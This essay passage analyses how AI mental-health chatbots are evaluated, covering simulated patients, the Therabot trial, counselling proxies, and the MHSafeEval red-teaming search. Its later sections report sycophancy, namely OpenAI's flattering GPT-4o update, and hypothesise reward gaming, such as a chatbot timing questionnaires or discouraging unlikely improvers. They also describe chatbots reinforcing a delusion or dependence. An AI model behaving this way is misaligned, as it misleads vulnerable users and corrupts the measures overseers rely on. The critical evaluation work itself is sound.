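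A counsellor who offered such a patient a few stock phrases could appear very effective. But we can't attribute the improvement entirely to the simulated patients, because they all talked to an AI counsellor, which may have steered them towards solutions faster than the listeners in the human conversations did. The researchers found the same pattern with a second AI counsellor, but had no human counsellor talk to the simulated patients.

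The human conversations come from crowdworkers and actors, because privacy rules make recordings of real therapy hard to obtain. People typing to a stranger for payment may write less than patients would, so 18 words may not be the correct length. But mental health professionals who read the simulated conversations independently complained that many of the patients were too polished and self-aware for an early session.

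*PSI-Bench* concludes that the framework affected realism more than the choice of model did, but its published scores support only the narrower claim that the framework mattered more than model size. Switching frameworks changed the overall score by about 8 points out of 100 on average, as did switching from one model to another within a framework. The PATIENT-Ψ framework beat Roleplay-doh with six of the seven models and practically tied with the other. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, got the highest score, and the 20-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's gpt-oss beat the 120-billion version in both frameworks. Someone who wants a realistic patient should therefore try several models rather than assume that the largest will be best.

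The benchmark's ranking of simulators agreed well with the judgments of 20 mental health professionals, who chose the more realistic of two conversations. Kappa was 0.82 between the benchmark and the majority vote of five professionals, but only 0.43 among the professionals themselves. The 0.82 comes only from pairs of simulators at least four places apart in the ranking. The benchmark can evidently tell a fairly good simulator from a poor one, but this result doesn't show much about how well it ranks simulators with similar scores.

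### Keeping the facts while changing the manner

A realistic simulated patient should react to the interviewer, but its answers may then stop matching the profile used as the answer key. Suppose the profile specifies five months of low mood and six months of seeing friends less. The interviewer asks, "During these six months of low mood, what has changed?" If the patient accepts the six-month figure and repeats it later, an interviewer who writes it down will lose a point for reporting what the patient said.

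*PsyInterviewee* attempts to vary the patient's manner while keeping the facts fixed. One part of the system holds the patient's profile, which the conversation can't change. Another tracks the interviewer's behavior and sets how much the patient discloses and in what tone. The patient may answer a gentle question more fully and resist a pushy one, but the system checks every reply against the profile before sending it. If the profile doesn't mention medication, the patient can neither confirm nor flatly deny having taken any.

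*PsyInterviewee* tested 30 profiles in 25-turn interviews, which two AI judges scored from 1 to 5. Its simulator averaged 3.96 with one judge and 3.11 with the other on keeping to the facts, ahead of the best competing simulators at 3.47 and 2.50. Removing the protected profile lowered the first judge's score for stating only supported clinical facts from 3.57 to 1.55. This is good evidence that the protection works, but the second judge gave the full system only 2.31 on that item, so the simulator still gets facts wrong.

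The evidence that the simulator reacts like a real person is much weaker. Most of its advantage came from adjusting the length of its answers. It handled personal boundaries only slightly better than its competitors, and it did worse than the best of them at taking account of earlier parts of the conversation. No clinician reviewed the scores, and one of the judges was the same model that played the patients.

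### Do simulated results hold up with people?

A simulator could be unrealistic in all these ways and still predict how well an interviewer will do with real patients. Testing this requires the same interviewer to talk to both the simulator and real patients.

*WiseMind* (Wu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that its diagnostic system was right 85.6% of the time across 1,206 simulated conversations and 180 sessions with real users. However, that figure comes only from simulated conversations, and probably from very few of them. It is the average of 87.5% for depression, 93.3% for bipolar disorder and 76.0% for anxiety. The study covered 24 depressive, 15 bipolar and 25 anxiety diagnoses, and the three rates match 21, 14 and 19 correct diagnoses out of those totals. The 85.6% therefore seems to rest on 64 conversations.

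The real users were six people with backgrounds in computing and human–computer interaction. They retold the simulated patients' life stories in their own words, then rated how helpful and empathetic the system was. Each story came with a diagnosis, so Wu and colleagues could have calculated accuracy for these sessions too, but they report only the ratings. It is therefore unclear whether the system diagnoses real people as accurately as it diagnoses simulated patients.

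*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026) provides a much better test. The team, led by Google DeepMind, trained a small Gemini model on simulated psychiatric interviews and compared it with the same model without that training on 60 cases. In each case, both versions interviewed a simulated patient and a psychiatrist playing the same patient. Other psychiatrists graded the interviews with the psychiatrists playing patients, and an AI rater graded all the interviews.

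Training helped in every comparison. The psychiatrists gave the trained model the higher score in 46 of the 60 cases. But the simulation exaggerated the benefit. With the same AI rater throughout, the average gain was 0.21 on a 0-to-1 scale when psychiatrists played the patients and 0.34 when the patients were simulated.

The AI rater made the exaggeration worse. The effect size, meaning the average gain divided by how much the gain varies from case to case, was 0.71 with human patients and human raters, 1.48 with human patients and the AI rater, and 2.11 when both were AI. A developer who saw only the last figure would expect a far more consistent improvement than the psychiatrists found.

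The simulation also did not show which cases the training had helped with. Across the 60 cases, the gains in simulation correlated at only 0.09 with those the psychiatrists recorded. Some of this is noise, since only one psychiatrist graded each transcript. On identical transcripts, the AI rater's gains correlated at 0.40 with the psychiatrists'. But when the AI rater graded both sets of interviews, the correlation between gains with simulated and human patients was still only 0.14. A hospital could not rely on the simulated result to tell whether the training had improved interviews with psychotic patients in particular.

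The trained model took a median of 16 turns with simulated patients and 60 with the psychiatrists, while the untrained version took 8 with both. The psychiatrists may have made the trained model ask more questions to get each fact. However, the two sets of interviews also used different software, and Schmidgall and colleagues didn't test how much that mattered. Psychiatrists also differ from real patients because they know which details matter and may present a textbook illness, so the gap could easily be wider with real patients.

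### Users who are too helpful

The largest comparison with ordinary people comes from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 451 people to play customers in 165 tasks, such as booking a flight or returning an order. The same AI agent served 31 simulated customers. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Most of the simulated customers made it look better, with success rates as high as 77.8%.

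The simulated customers gave full names, order numbers and dates before the agent asked, and they were patient with its mistakes. About 29% of people's messages were very short, while only 1% of GPT-4o's were. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% of people's. A simulated psychiatric patient that behaved the same way might mention a manic episode before being asked about it.

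The success rates may be unreliable because the automatic scoring often disagreed with the participants about whether the agent had succeeded. Zhou and colleagues also warn that their results may not extend to clinical conversations. A customer wants the agent to have the order number, but a patient may have reasons to hide what the interviewer needs, so over-cooperative simulations could be an even bigger problem in psychiatry.

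Simulations don't always overstate an agent's performance, however. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) grouped retail tasks from the same benchmark by how often an agent had succeeded with simulated customers. On tasks where the agent had failed all five times, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five, its success rate with people was only 39.0%. Part of the first gap would appear even with a perfect simulator, because an agent can fail five times by bad luck on a task it sometimes completes, but luck is a poor explanation for the second gap.

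The simulation was also more accurate for some groups than others. Its success rates were off by an average of 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group. Changing the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 points. If Seshadri and colleagues' findings carry over to psychiatry, an interviewer could have a good average score with one simulated patient model and still work badly for a particular group.

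### What the remedies restore

The obvious remedy is to tell the model to vary its answers, but this achieves little. In *The Average Patient*, the researchers tried several changes to the instructions with seven models and measured the variety of the PHQ-9 answers as a percentage of that among real people with the same totals:

| What the model received | Variety, median (range) |
|---|---|
| Severity only | 16% (9–29) |
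| Severity and a reminder that people differ | 29% (26–44) |
| Severity and a short biography | 23% (17–29) |
| A target total instead of a severity | 35% (27–51) |
| A target total and five real people's answers | 48% (31–57) |
| Detailed personas written with psychologists | 41% (32–50) |
| Counselling intake forms | 39% (33–42) |

Larger models and extra reasoning didn't solve the problem either. None of the 52 set-ups the researchers tried exceeded 57%. Adding random noise can make the answers as varied as real ones, but it destroys the connections between symptoms. In real people, physical symptoms of depression such as poor sleep and tiredness tend to occur together.

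Simulations work better when the model doesn't choose the patient's symptoms. When the researchers gave it a real person's nine answers and asked it only to put them into words, the interviews preserved half to two thirds of the variety in the original answers. This method also produces patients who lack some symptoms, so the test can catch an interviewer that reports every symptom as present. If privacy rules prevent the use of real answers, a statistical model fitted to survey data can generate substitutes. These are about as varied as real profiles, but they too lose some of the connections between symptoms.

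Some exaggeration remains. When a profile said that a problem occurred on "several days", the graduate students reading the interview rated it as more frequent 75% of the time. The language model probably made mild symptoms sound worse when turning them into conversation. This would explain why the interviewer still put only about half of these patients in the right severity range.

Giving simulated patients real symptoms doesn't make them hard to interview, so other remedies change how they communicate. *VeriSim* (2026) adds realistic communication problems, such as wandering off the subject, to simulated medical patients. Qwen 2.5 72B's diagnostic accuracy fell from 84.5% to 69.2%, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 82.1% to 65.5%, although both models asked about a third more questions. Two human evaluators found that 93.3% of the conversations they checked still kept to the medical facts. The lower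 scores show that the models had been relying on clear answers, but a comparison with real patients would be needed to show that the added difficulty matches a real clinic's.

Rules about when the patient may disclose each fact also help. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, experts found at least one error in 4 of 30 interviews with patients who followed such rules, compared with 16 of 30 when the model acted out the case without them.

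Fixing one fault can make another worse, though. Zhou and colleagues rewrote the instructions for GPT-5-mini to correct the differences they had found. Some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and it became worse at predicting when the agent would succeed.

They recommend using simulations for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the agents' ranking stays the same. This would be worthwhile in psychiatry too, ideally with real patients, as in Brodeur and colleagues' clinic study.

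## Can a client's later improvement show that the counselling was good?

Researchers can't use simulated patients to learn whether counselling helps people, because no real person is being counselled. With real clients, they can check whether the clients feel better afterwards, without asking experts what a good reply looks like. If a chatbot's clients recover equally well with and without a reminder that it's an AI, the dispute between Psychiatrists A and C matters much less.

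People feel better for many reasons. A well-designed trial can show that a counselling programme helps on average, but rarely that a particular piece of counselling was good. The quicker measures that developers use instead are only weakly related to recovery.

### From 18 to 11

Suppose a client scores 18 on the PHQ-9, has six weeks of counselling and then scores 11. Another client also scores 18, spends the six weeks on a waiting list and then scores 15. The first improved by 7 points and the second by 3, a difference of 4.

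The second client may have improved because many depressions lift on their own. Another possible reason is regression to the mean. People tend to seek help when they feel unusually bad, so their next score is likely to be less extreme. If the average score in the population they come from is 8, and scores six weeks apart correlate at 0.7, then the expected second score for someone who starts at 18 is

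8 + 0.7 × (18 − 8) = 15

The waiting client's whole improvement could therefore have happened without any change in the population's average.

The counselled client would probably have improved somewhat for the same reasons, so 4 points is a better estimate of the counselling's effect than 7. But a 4-point difference between two people doesn't show that the counselling helped, because changes in depression scores often have a standard deviation of about 6 points. With that much variation, two people on the same waiting list would typically differ by nearly 7 points in how much they changed.

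Suppose the same figures are averages for two groups of 100 people, assigned at random. The groups should be similar in severity, income and everything else, apart from chance differences, which give the 4-point difference a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. Researchers can then credit the 4 points to being offered the programme instead of having to wait. That effect includes the counselling, the expectation of getting better and the regular attention. It may also include harm from waiting, if people on the list are disappointed or put off looking for other help.

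Dropout can inflate the difference. Suppose 30 of the 100 counselled clients get no benefit and leave, and the other 70 improve by 7 points. If the researchers count only those who stayed, they will report an average improvement of 7 points. The average for all 100 is 4.9, so the advantage over the waiting list is 1.9 points, not 4.

An average also hides differences between clients. An average gain of 4 points from the programme could mean that everyone gained 4, or that half gained 8 and the rest nothing. Without random assignment, differences between clients can determine which counsellor appears better, since one whose clients mostly have recent, mild depression will usually have better results than one whose clients have been ill for years.

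Finally, the PHQ-9 may miss harm because it doesn't ask about mania. If the woman with the online shop had another spell of high energy during counselling, she might report that she felt interested in everything and wasn't tired. Her score could fall from 18 to 3 while she spent the rest of her savings. Researchers have to look for such harms separately, and trials of CBT chatbots do so inconsistently or not at all, according to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*.

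### The Therabot trial

The best-known trial of a generative chatbot for therapy is *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025). It tested Therabot, which a team at Dartmouth College trained on dialogues based on CBT and other established practice. The researchers recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had symptoms of depression or generalized anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks, with daily prompts to use it, and put the other 104 on a waiting list for eight weeks. Therabot's users spent more than six hours with it on average.

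These are the average changes in symptoms, each on its own scale:

| Symptoms | Therabot, 4 weeks | Waiting list, 4 weeks | Therabot, 8 weeks | Waiting list, 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | −6.13 | −2.63 | −7.93 | −4.22 |
| Generalized anxiety | −2.32 | −0.13 | −3.18 | −1.11 |
| Eating disorder concerns | −9.83 | −1.66 | −10.23 | −3.70 |

Therabot did significantly better than the waiting list in all three groups, but publicity for the trial has made the benefit look larger than it was. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports reductions of 51% in depressive symptoms, 31% in anxiety and 19% in eating disorder concerns, without mentioning that people on the waiting list also improved. The 51% seems to be the change at eight weeks, which would mean that the depressed users started at about 15.5 points. If the depressed people on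 the waiting list started at the same level, their symptoms fell by 27% without the chatbot, more than half of the advertised improvement.

That leaves 3.7 points, close to the difference in the invented example. The trial reports an effect size (d) of 0.85 to 0.90 for depression, where 0.8 is conventionally considered large, but these values come from a statistical model based on odds. An ordinary d, which is the difference between the average changes divided by their standard deviation, would be about 0.6. That is still a good result, but comparing the published 0.9 with an ordinary d from another trial would overstate Therabot's effect.

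Staff also monitored the conversations and could step in, so the trial tested a chatbot with human supervision. Its developers warn that such systems can be dangerous to people in a crisis without a clinician's oversight.

### What the other group gets

A waiting list controls for natural recovery and regression to the mean, but not for the expectation of getting better. An active control gives the comparison group something they might also expect to help, such as a self-help book or another chatbot. *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda* compared a relationship chatbot with a writing task. The researchers asked the writing group to rate how well the task had worked, only to make the two conditions more alike.

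*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found a larger effect on depression when the control group had a book (0.53 in five studies) than when it was on a waiting list (0.19 in three studies). A book is unlikely to be worse than no treatment, so the studies probably differed in other ways, such as the chatbot or the severity of the depression. In two studies where the control group had conventional care, the difference was not significant, but two studies are too few to show that a chatbot is as good as conventional care.

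A general-purpose chatbot is an especially useful control because it also offers attention and conversation. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* assigned people to a chatbot based on solution-focused therapy, to ChatGPT or to no intervention for three weeks. Depressive symptoms fell significantly more in both chatbot groups than in the group with no intervention. Without the ChatGPT group, the researchers might have credited the therapeutic method with a benefit that ChatGPT also produced. But ChatGPT may do a fair amount of competent counselling, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the benefit came from expectation.

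*GenAI-DBT* (2026) compared three ways of teaching mindfulness skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment that helps people manage strong emotions. It assigned 45 students to a specialised chatbot, a general-purpose one or a web page. The groups differed less in the emotions they reported than in their use of the programmes. But with about 15 students per group, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation or more, which is larger than Therabot's effect on depression. It could easily have missed a useful benefit.

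The wider evidence for generative chatbots is also less settled than the Therabot trial suggests. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* pooled 17 comparisons among adolescents and young adults and found an average effect of 0.43 on depression. The effect for generative chatbots alone may be large, but the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant. Older chatbots, which choose from prepared replies or follow fixed rules, had significant effects.

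### One question in six hours

Even a perfect trial would only measure the effect of a whole programme. In six hours of conversation, a chatbot decides many times whether to comfort, question, advise or change the subject, and a single PHQ-9 total at the end can't show which of those decisions helped.

Suppose a chatbot never asks about mania, and this leaves one client in 100 worse off by 10 points. The group's average worsens by only 0.1 points. With a standard deviation of 6, a trial would need about 57,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that:

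16 × (6 / 0.1)² = 57,600

With 100 people per group, the chatbot could make this mistake every time it mattered, and its group could still improve much more than the waiting-list group.

A good judgment can also precede a bad outcome. A counsellor may rightly help a client leave a violent partner, and the client's depression score may rise for months while she looks for somewhere to live.

Researchers can test a single decision by randomising it. For example, they could have a chatbot ask about sleep in the first session with half of its clients and in the third session with the rest. This works for common decisions whose effects appear quickly. It cannot show whether a chatbot should ask a despairing client about suicide, because nobody could ethically tell the chatbot not to ask.

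### Do skilled sessions lead to better outcomes?

Because outcomes take so long to measure, developers look for proxies they can observe during or soon after a session. *GenAI-DBT*, for example, analysed the emotional tone of what students typed. The tone became more positive with both chatbots, by 4.28 points with the specialised one and 1.59 with the other (d = 0.99). This difference was much clearer than any in the students' broader self-reports, but people may type more cheerfully because a chatbot has encouraged them to, without feeling better the next day.

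Another quick proxy for good counselling is whether people take the advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. That shows the AI influenced them, which is good only if its advice was good.

For human therapists, researchers have spent decades testing two more serious proxies. Adherence is how closely a therapist follows the methods of a particular therapy, and competence is how skilfully the therapist applies them. Power, Noble and colleagues (2022), in *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes*, combined studies in which trained raters scored real sessions:

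| What the raters scored | Correlation with outcome | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence | 0.06 (not significant) | 37 |
| Adherence, allowing for differences between therapists | 0.04 (not significant) | 8 |
| Competence | 0.17 | 32 |
| Competence, allowing for differences between therapists | 0.03 (not significant) | 7 |

An earlier analysis, from 2010, found even weaker correlations of 0.02 for adherence and 0.07 for competence. Squaring the later figure for competence, 0.17, gives 0.03, so competence accounts for about 3% of the variation in how clients fare.

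Skill may still matter. Most of these therapists worked in trials that trained and supervised them, so there may have been few really bad ones to compare. Errors in the ratings also weaken any correlation. The 0.03 comes from only 517 patients, and its margin of error runs from −0.15 to 0.21, which includes the 0.17. The link also seems stronger in some areas. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* cites a meta-analysis of CBT that found a correlation of 0.38 between competence and outcome for depression. But according to ConsultantLive's *Study finds no link between therapist CBT skill and patient outcomes*, the paper's own results from ordinary clinics did not support the idea that more skilful therapists would get better outcomes.

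This matters for chatbots because researchers now score them on the same scales as human therapists. In *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues (2026) gave 65 students with mild to moderate distress one 30-minute CBT session with a chatbot. Trained graduate students rated the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which has the same 66-point maximum as the scale Huang and colleagues gave their LLM judge. The researchers compared the results with those of 18 earlier studies of human therapists.

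Dolan reports in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (2026) that the chatbot scored 38.1 on average and the humans 40.3. The usual threshold for competence is 40, which the chatbot reached in 30 of the 65 sessions. It was better than the humans at showing empathy and collaborating with the client, but worse at identifying important beliefs and adapting its methods to the person.

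The comparison with humans depends heavily on which studies one trusts. The chatbot was significantly worse than the humans overall (d = −0.30), about level with them in the six best studies (−0.08) and clearly better in the five of medium quality (0.52). Its overall deficit must therefore come mainly from the remaining studies, presumably the weakest, whose raters may have been generous. The chatbot's raters also knew they were scoring an AI, which may have affected their scores. Dolan's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* (2026) describes research in which people's opinion of a therapy transcript depended on whether they believed a human or an AI was speaking.

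Even if we accept the gap of 0.30, multiplying it by the correlation of 0.17 predicts a difference in client outcomes of only 0.05 standard deviations, or roughly a third of a point on the PHQ-9. Herbener also warns more generally that observable skill isn't the same as effectiveness.

Skill scales are more useful for finding particular faults. *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* describes a GPT-4o chatbot that helps people plan rewarding activities. In 48 sessions with simulated users, the chatbot scored above the satisfactory level on 13 of 14 components. But experts noticed that it often accepted whatever activity the user proposed without checking whether it was suitable or feasible. A developer can correct this fault long before a trial could show whether it harms clients.

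### The working alliance

The proxy with the best record is the working alliance, the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on the goals and tasks of therapy. Researchers usually measure it by asking clients how far they agree with statements such as "My therapist and I respect each other". *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) combined 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients. The correlation between alliance and outcome was 0.278 for face-to-face therapy and 0.275 for internet therapy.

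This is more than four times the correlation for adherence, but it accounts for only 8% of the variation in outcomes. Improvement may also lead to a better alliance, since clients who already feel better may think more highly of their therapist. *Does Practice Make Perfect?* cites a meta-analysis which found that, early in treatment, a better alliance predicted later improvement and improvement also predicted a better alliance.

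Evidence about AI is more limited. In *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, a stronger alliance predicted slightly lower anxiety in the next phase of treatment (p = 0.037), but anxiety did not significantly predict later alliance. The analysis was exploratory and covered 86 people who received feedback from either a human or an AI. It compared different people with one another, so the result may reflect a greater chance of recovery among people who get on well with any helper.

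Goldsmith, Lewis and colleagues (2015), in *Psychological treatments for early psychosis can be beneficial or harmful*, used a stronger method for separating cause from effect. They had data from 308 people in an early episode of psychosis, whom a trial had randomly assigned to CBT, supportive counselling or routine care alone. The random assignment let them estimate therapy's effect at different levels of alliance. They found that therapy helped people with a good alliance and harmed those with a poor one. The estimate depends on assumptions about how the assignment affected symptoms, but it's a good reason to take a bad relationship seriously.

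People quickly form an alliance with a chatbot. Therabot's users rated theirs about as highly as clients rate human therapists. In *Anna vs. Judith*, which compared two AI-delivered therapies for social anxiety, the average alliance scores were 22.3 and 21.7 after the first week and rose only to 25.1 and 24.2 by the fourth. Scores that start high and are similar for two quite different therapies don't help much in choosing between the therapies.

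It's also unclear whether the 0.278 applies to chatbots. A human therapist has limited time and will sometimes disagree with a client, so a client's belief that "my therapist appreciates me" may reflect real work, but a chatbot can express appreciation in every sentence.

### What users like and what experts notice

The easiest proxy for good counselling is to ask users whether a reply was helpful. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a survey of people who had used chatbots in this way, more than three quarters called them rather or very helpful and 11% reported a negative experience. Some of the complaints were about flattery, but users could not have reported flattery they didn't notice.

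*What Users Cannot See* tested how much users notice. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Luna answer about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were upset or wanted advice. It answered each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Raters then distinguished between soothing the person, offering another way to see the situation, and agreeing with the person about who or what was to blame.

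If a woman writes that her sister cancelled dinner out of selfishness, a reply can soothe her ("that must have hurt") without endorsing her interpretation ("she clearly doesn't care about you"). The friend and therapist versions both soothed more than the standard version. The friend version also endorsed more and offered fewer alternatives, while the therapist version endorsed less and offered more alternatives.

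Ninety-four adults without clinical training rated some of the replies. They found the friend and the therapist almost equally helpful, with averages of 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. Most of the lay raters noticed a form of endorsement in 18 of the 30 cases where two clinically trained raters had both marked it.

This is good evidence that helpfulness ratings can miss endorsement, but the two experts agreed only moderately about endorsement themselves (kappa 0.40). The average of about three lay ratings reached 0.41 against the average of the two experts' ratings. Another expert of the same quality would be expected to reach about 0.48, so the lay raters as a group were not far behind.

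The equal helpfulness ratings are also less surprising given that the two personas weren't very different. The friend agreed with the user's explanation of events in only 13 more replies out of every 100 than the other persona did. Comparing replies that differ only in endorsement would be a better test of whether people like it. The raters were also reading replies to other people's posts, and someone whose own sister has just let her down may be much keener to hear that she is right.

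Endorsement is sometimes correct, since the sister may really be selfish. The study measured only what the replies contained, so it can't show that the friend's version harmed anyone.

Other experiments come closer to showing harm. *Tailored to you* cites work by Cheng and colleagues, who found that models flatter people more than human advisers do, and that this can change how people feel about their relationships. People who discussed a conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person, yet they rated its answers more highly.

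### When approval becomes the target

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it much more flattering. The model praised bad ideas, and OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had, among other changes, added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, the case doesn't prove that the ratings alone caused the problem.

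The tests failed to prevent the problem. The automatic evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the model in a trial release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway. It had relied partly on user approval both to train the model and to judge whether the training had worked.

Even a slight preference for flattery can have a large effect when developers train on it. Suppose users give an average of 4.5 out of 5 to a reply that says the sister is selfish, and 4.2 to one that sympathises and asks whether anything else could explain the cancelled dinner. A model that writes each kind half the time has an average rating of 4.35. If training only maximises the rating, the model will always write the first kind. Its average rises by just 0.15, but it never asks the useful question. Real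 training usually limits how far the model can change, so the shift would be smaller but in the same direction.

A proxy therefore fails under optimization when the system can raise it more easily in ways that don't help the client. A high correlation beforehand doesn't prevent this, because it describes how people or models behaved when nobody was rewarding them for raising the proxy. Thumbs-up ratings are particularly vulnerable, since agreeing with someone is easier than helping them. Alliance ratings have the same weakness, because clients who hear that they are always right may well report a strong bond. Skill ratings can also fail if a chatbot learns to display techniques when the client doesn't need them.

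Symptom scores are harder to manipulate, but a chatbot rewarded for lower PHQ-9 totals could still learn to give the questionnaire just after a comforting exchange, or to introduce it with "You seem so much better this week". It could also learn to discourage the clients least likely to improve, so that they leave before the final questionnaire. As with LLM judges, it helps to keep one measure out of training. For example, an interviewer who doesn't know which chatbot a client used could call six months later and ask about sleep, spending and whether the client still talks to her sister.

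## How can harmful tendencies be measured when they build up over a conversation?

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that the same grey car has been parked opposite his house for three days. The chatbot replies that this sounds unsettling and suggests noting when the car comes and goes. Later he says the car often leaves just after he does, and the chatbot praises his careful notes. When he mentions that his sister thinks he is imagining things, the chatbot says it hurts when family don't believe you. Finally he says he no longer sleeps at the front of the house, and the chatbot answers that everyone deserves to sleep where they feel safe.

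The chatbot never says in these replies that anyone is watching him, and each reply would be reasonable in some other conversation. But together they have given him a log of suspicious events, a reason to discount his sister, and approval for changing how he lives. If he is becoming psychotic, the chatbot has reinforced his delusion, and he would probably have given every reply a thumbs-up.

*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes similar patterns for other conditions. Telling someone with obsessive–compulsive disorder once that a door handle is clean does little harm, but the relief encourages them to ask again, and repeated reassurance keeps the compulsion going. Dependence can grow in the same way. A person who fears being abandoned asks whether the chatbot really cares, gets a warm answer, relies on the chatbot more and soon needs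 to be reassured again.

### What has to be scored

Scoring the replies one at a time would miss most of this. An evaluator has to read the whole conversation and check whether the man's belief has grown stronger and whether he has fewer people to turn to. How the conversation unfolds matters as well as how it ends. A chatbot that suggests seeing a doctor in its second reply has done better than one that suggests it in the tenth, after helping to plan a confrontation with the driver.

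The evaluator also needs to record the chatbot's part in the harm. Here the man raised the suspicion and the chatbot went along with it. If the chatbot had mentioned surveillance first, that would be a different fault, and its developer would need a different remedy.

Questions the chatbot fails to ask are the hardest to score. It never asked how the man was sleeping, whether he had felt watched before or whether he meant to confront anyone, so the transcript doesn't contain the answers. Weilnhammer and colleagues give the worst score for self-harm to a chatbot that repeatedly fails to respond to signs of high risk, which works if the user has given a sign. To catch a chatbot that never finds out, the tester needs a simulated user with a hidden plan who reveals it only when asked, as *DIPSY*'s patients do with their symptoms. A simpler method is to check whether the chatbot asked directly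 about suicidal thoughts, as Bentley and colleagues do.

### Searching for the worst conversation

*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) is a test built around the chatbot's role. It distinguishes seven kinds of harm by an AI counsellor: using toxic language, making false statements, gaslighting (making clients doubt their own perceptions), encouraging dependence, blaming, treating normal feelings as illness, and dismissing the client's concerns.

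For each kind of harm, the counsellor can have one of four roles: perpetrator, instigator, facilitator or enabler. The role depends on whether the counsellor or the client started the harmful exchange, and on whether the counsellor is involved directly or indirectly. A perpetrator starts the exchange and does the harm directly, while an enabler passively goes along with something the client began.

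There are 28 combinations, each with a severity scale from 1 ("completely safe") to 5 ("severe harm"). In one example, a client says that herbal supplements work as well as antidepressants and that he would rather take the supplements. The counsellor answers that some people do prefer natural approaches. This answer is a 4 on the scale, because a client on antidepressants could read it as permission to stop taking them.

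A language model plays the client, using one of 58 profiles and an instruction to draw out one of the 28 combinations in up to ten turns. An LLM judge then rates the counsellor. If the judge finds no harm, the system analyses why the approach failed and tries an improved one, up to five times. It keeps the worst conversation for each combination.

With this search, the eight chatbots failed in 91.4% to 99.7% of cases, compared with 53% to 87% on the first attempt. Limiting the conversation to a single exchange cut the failure rate from 92% to 15% for Llama 3.1 and from 98% to 16% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This suggests that longer conversations bring out more harm, although they also give the judge more chances to flag something by mistake.

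However, failure starts at level 2, "minimal concern", which is a very low threshold. In one level 2 example of gaslighting, a client says that coworkers are deliberately leaving him out of meetings. The counsellor says that exclusion is painful and gently asks whether there could be another explanation, which is roughly what the man with the grey car needed to hear. In the judge's ratings, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused or redirected the client in 86% of cases and failed in 97%. If both figures cover the same conversations, the model refused or redirected the client and still failed in at least 83% of them.

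### Why 87% agreement can mean little

To validate the judge, two experts marked 100 samples as harmful or not, and the researchers left out those on which an expert was neutral. The judge agreed with one expert on 87% of samples and with the other on 80%. Agreement was 78% when a sample counted as harmful only if both experts said so. The kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.33, 0.39 and 0.34, respectively.

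The published percentages for the first expert imply these counts:

| | Judge: harmful | Judge: not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert: harmful** | 75 | 7 |
| **Expert: not harmful** | 5 | 4 |

The expert called 82 of the 91 samples harmful. Someone who called every sample harmful would have agreed with the expert 90% of the time, more often than the judge did. Kappa is low because chance agreement was about 80%. This can happen when one answer is rare, as "harmless" was here.

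The judge rarely missed harm, catching 91% to 95% of it depending on the reference. But it wrongly flagged 5 of the 9 samples that the first expert considered harmless, and 14 of the 23 that the second did. Repeated attempts make such false alarms much more serious. Suppose a chatbot never does any harm, and the judge wrongly flags 40% of its conversations, independently each time. The chance of at least one flag in five attempts is

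1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%

A completely harmless chatbot could therefore get about the same score as the best one in the study. A second model judging the same replies agreed with the first judge on 41% to 62% of verdicts, depending on the chatbot. Both judges read the same replies, so the disagreement can't be due only to differences in the chatbots' behaviour, which is the explanation Lee and colleagues give. *MHSafeEval* is a good way to find conversations that a clinician should read, but I wouldn't use its failure rates to decide whether a chatbot is safe.

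### An audit of 810 conversations

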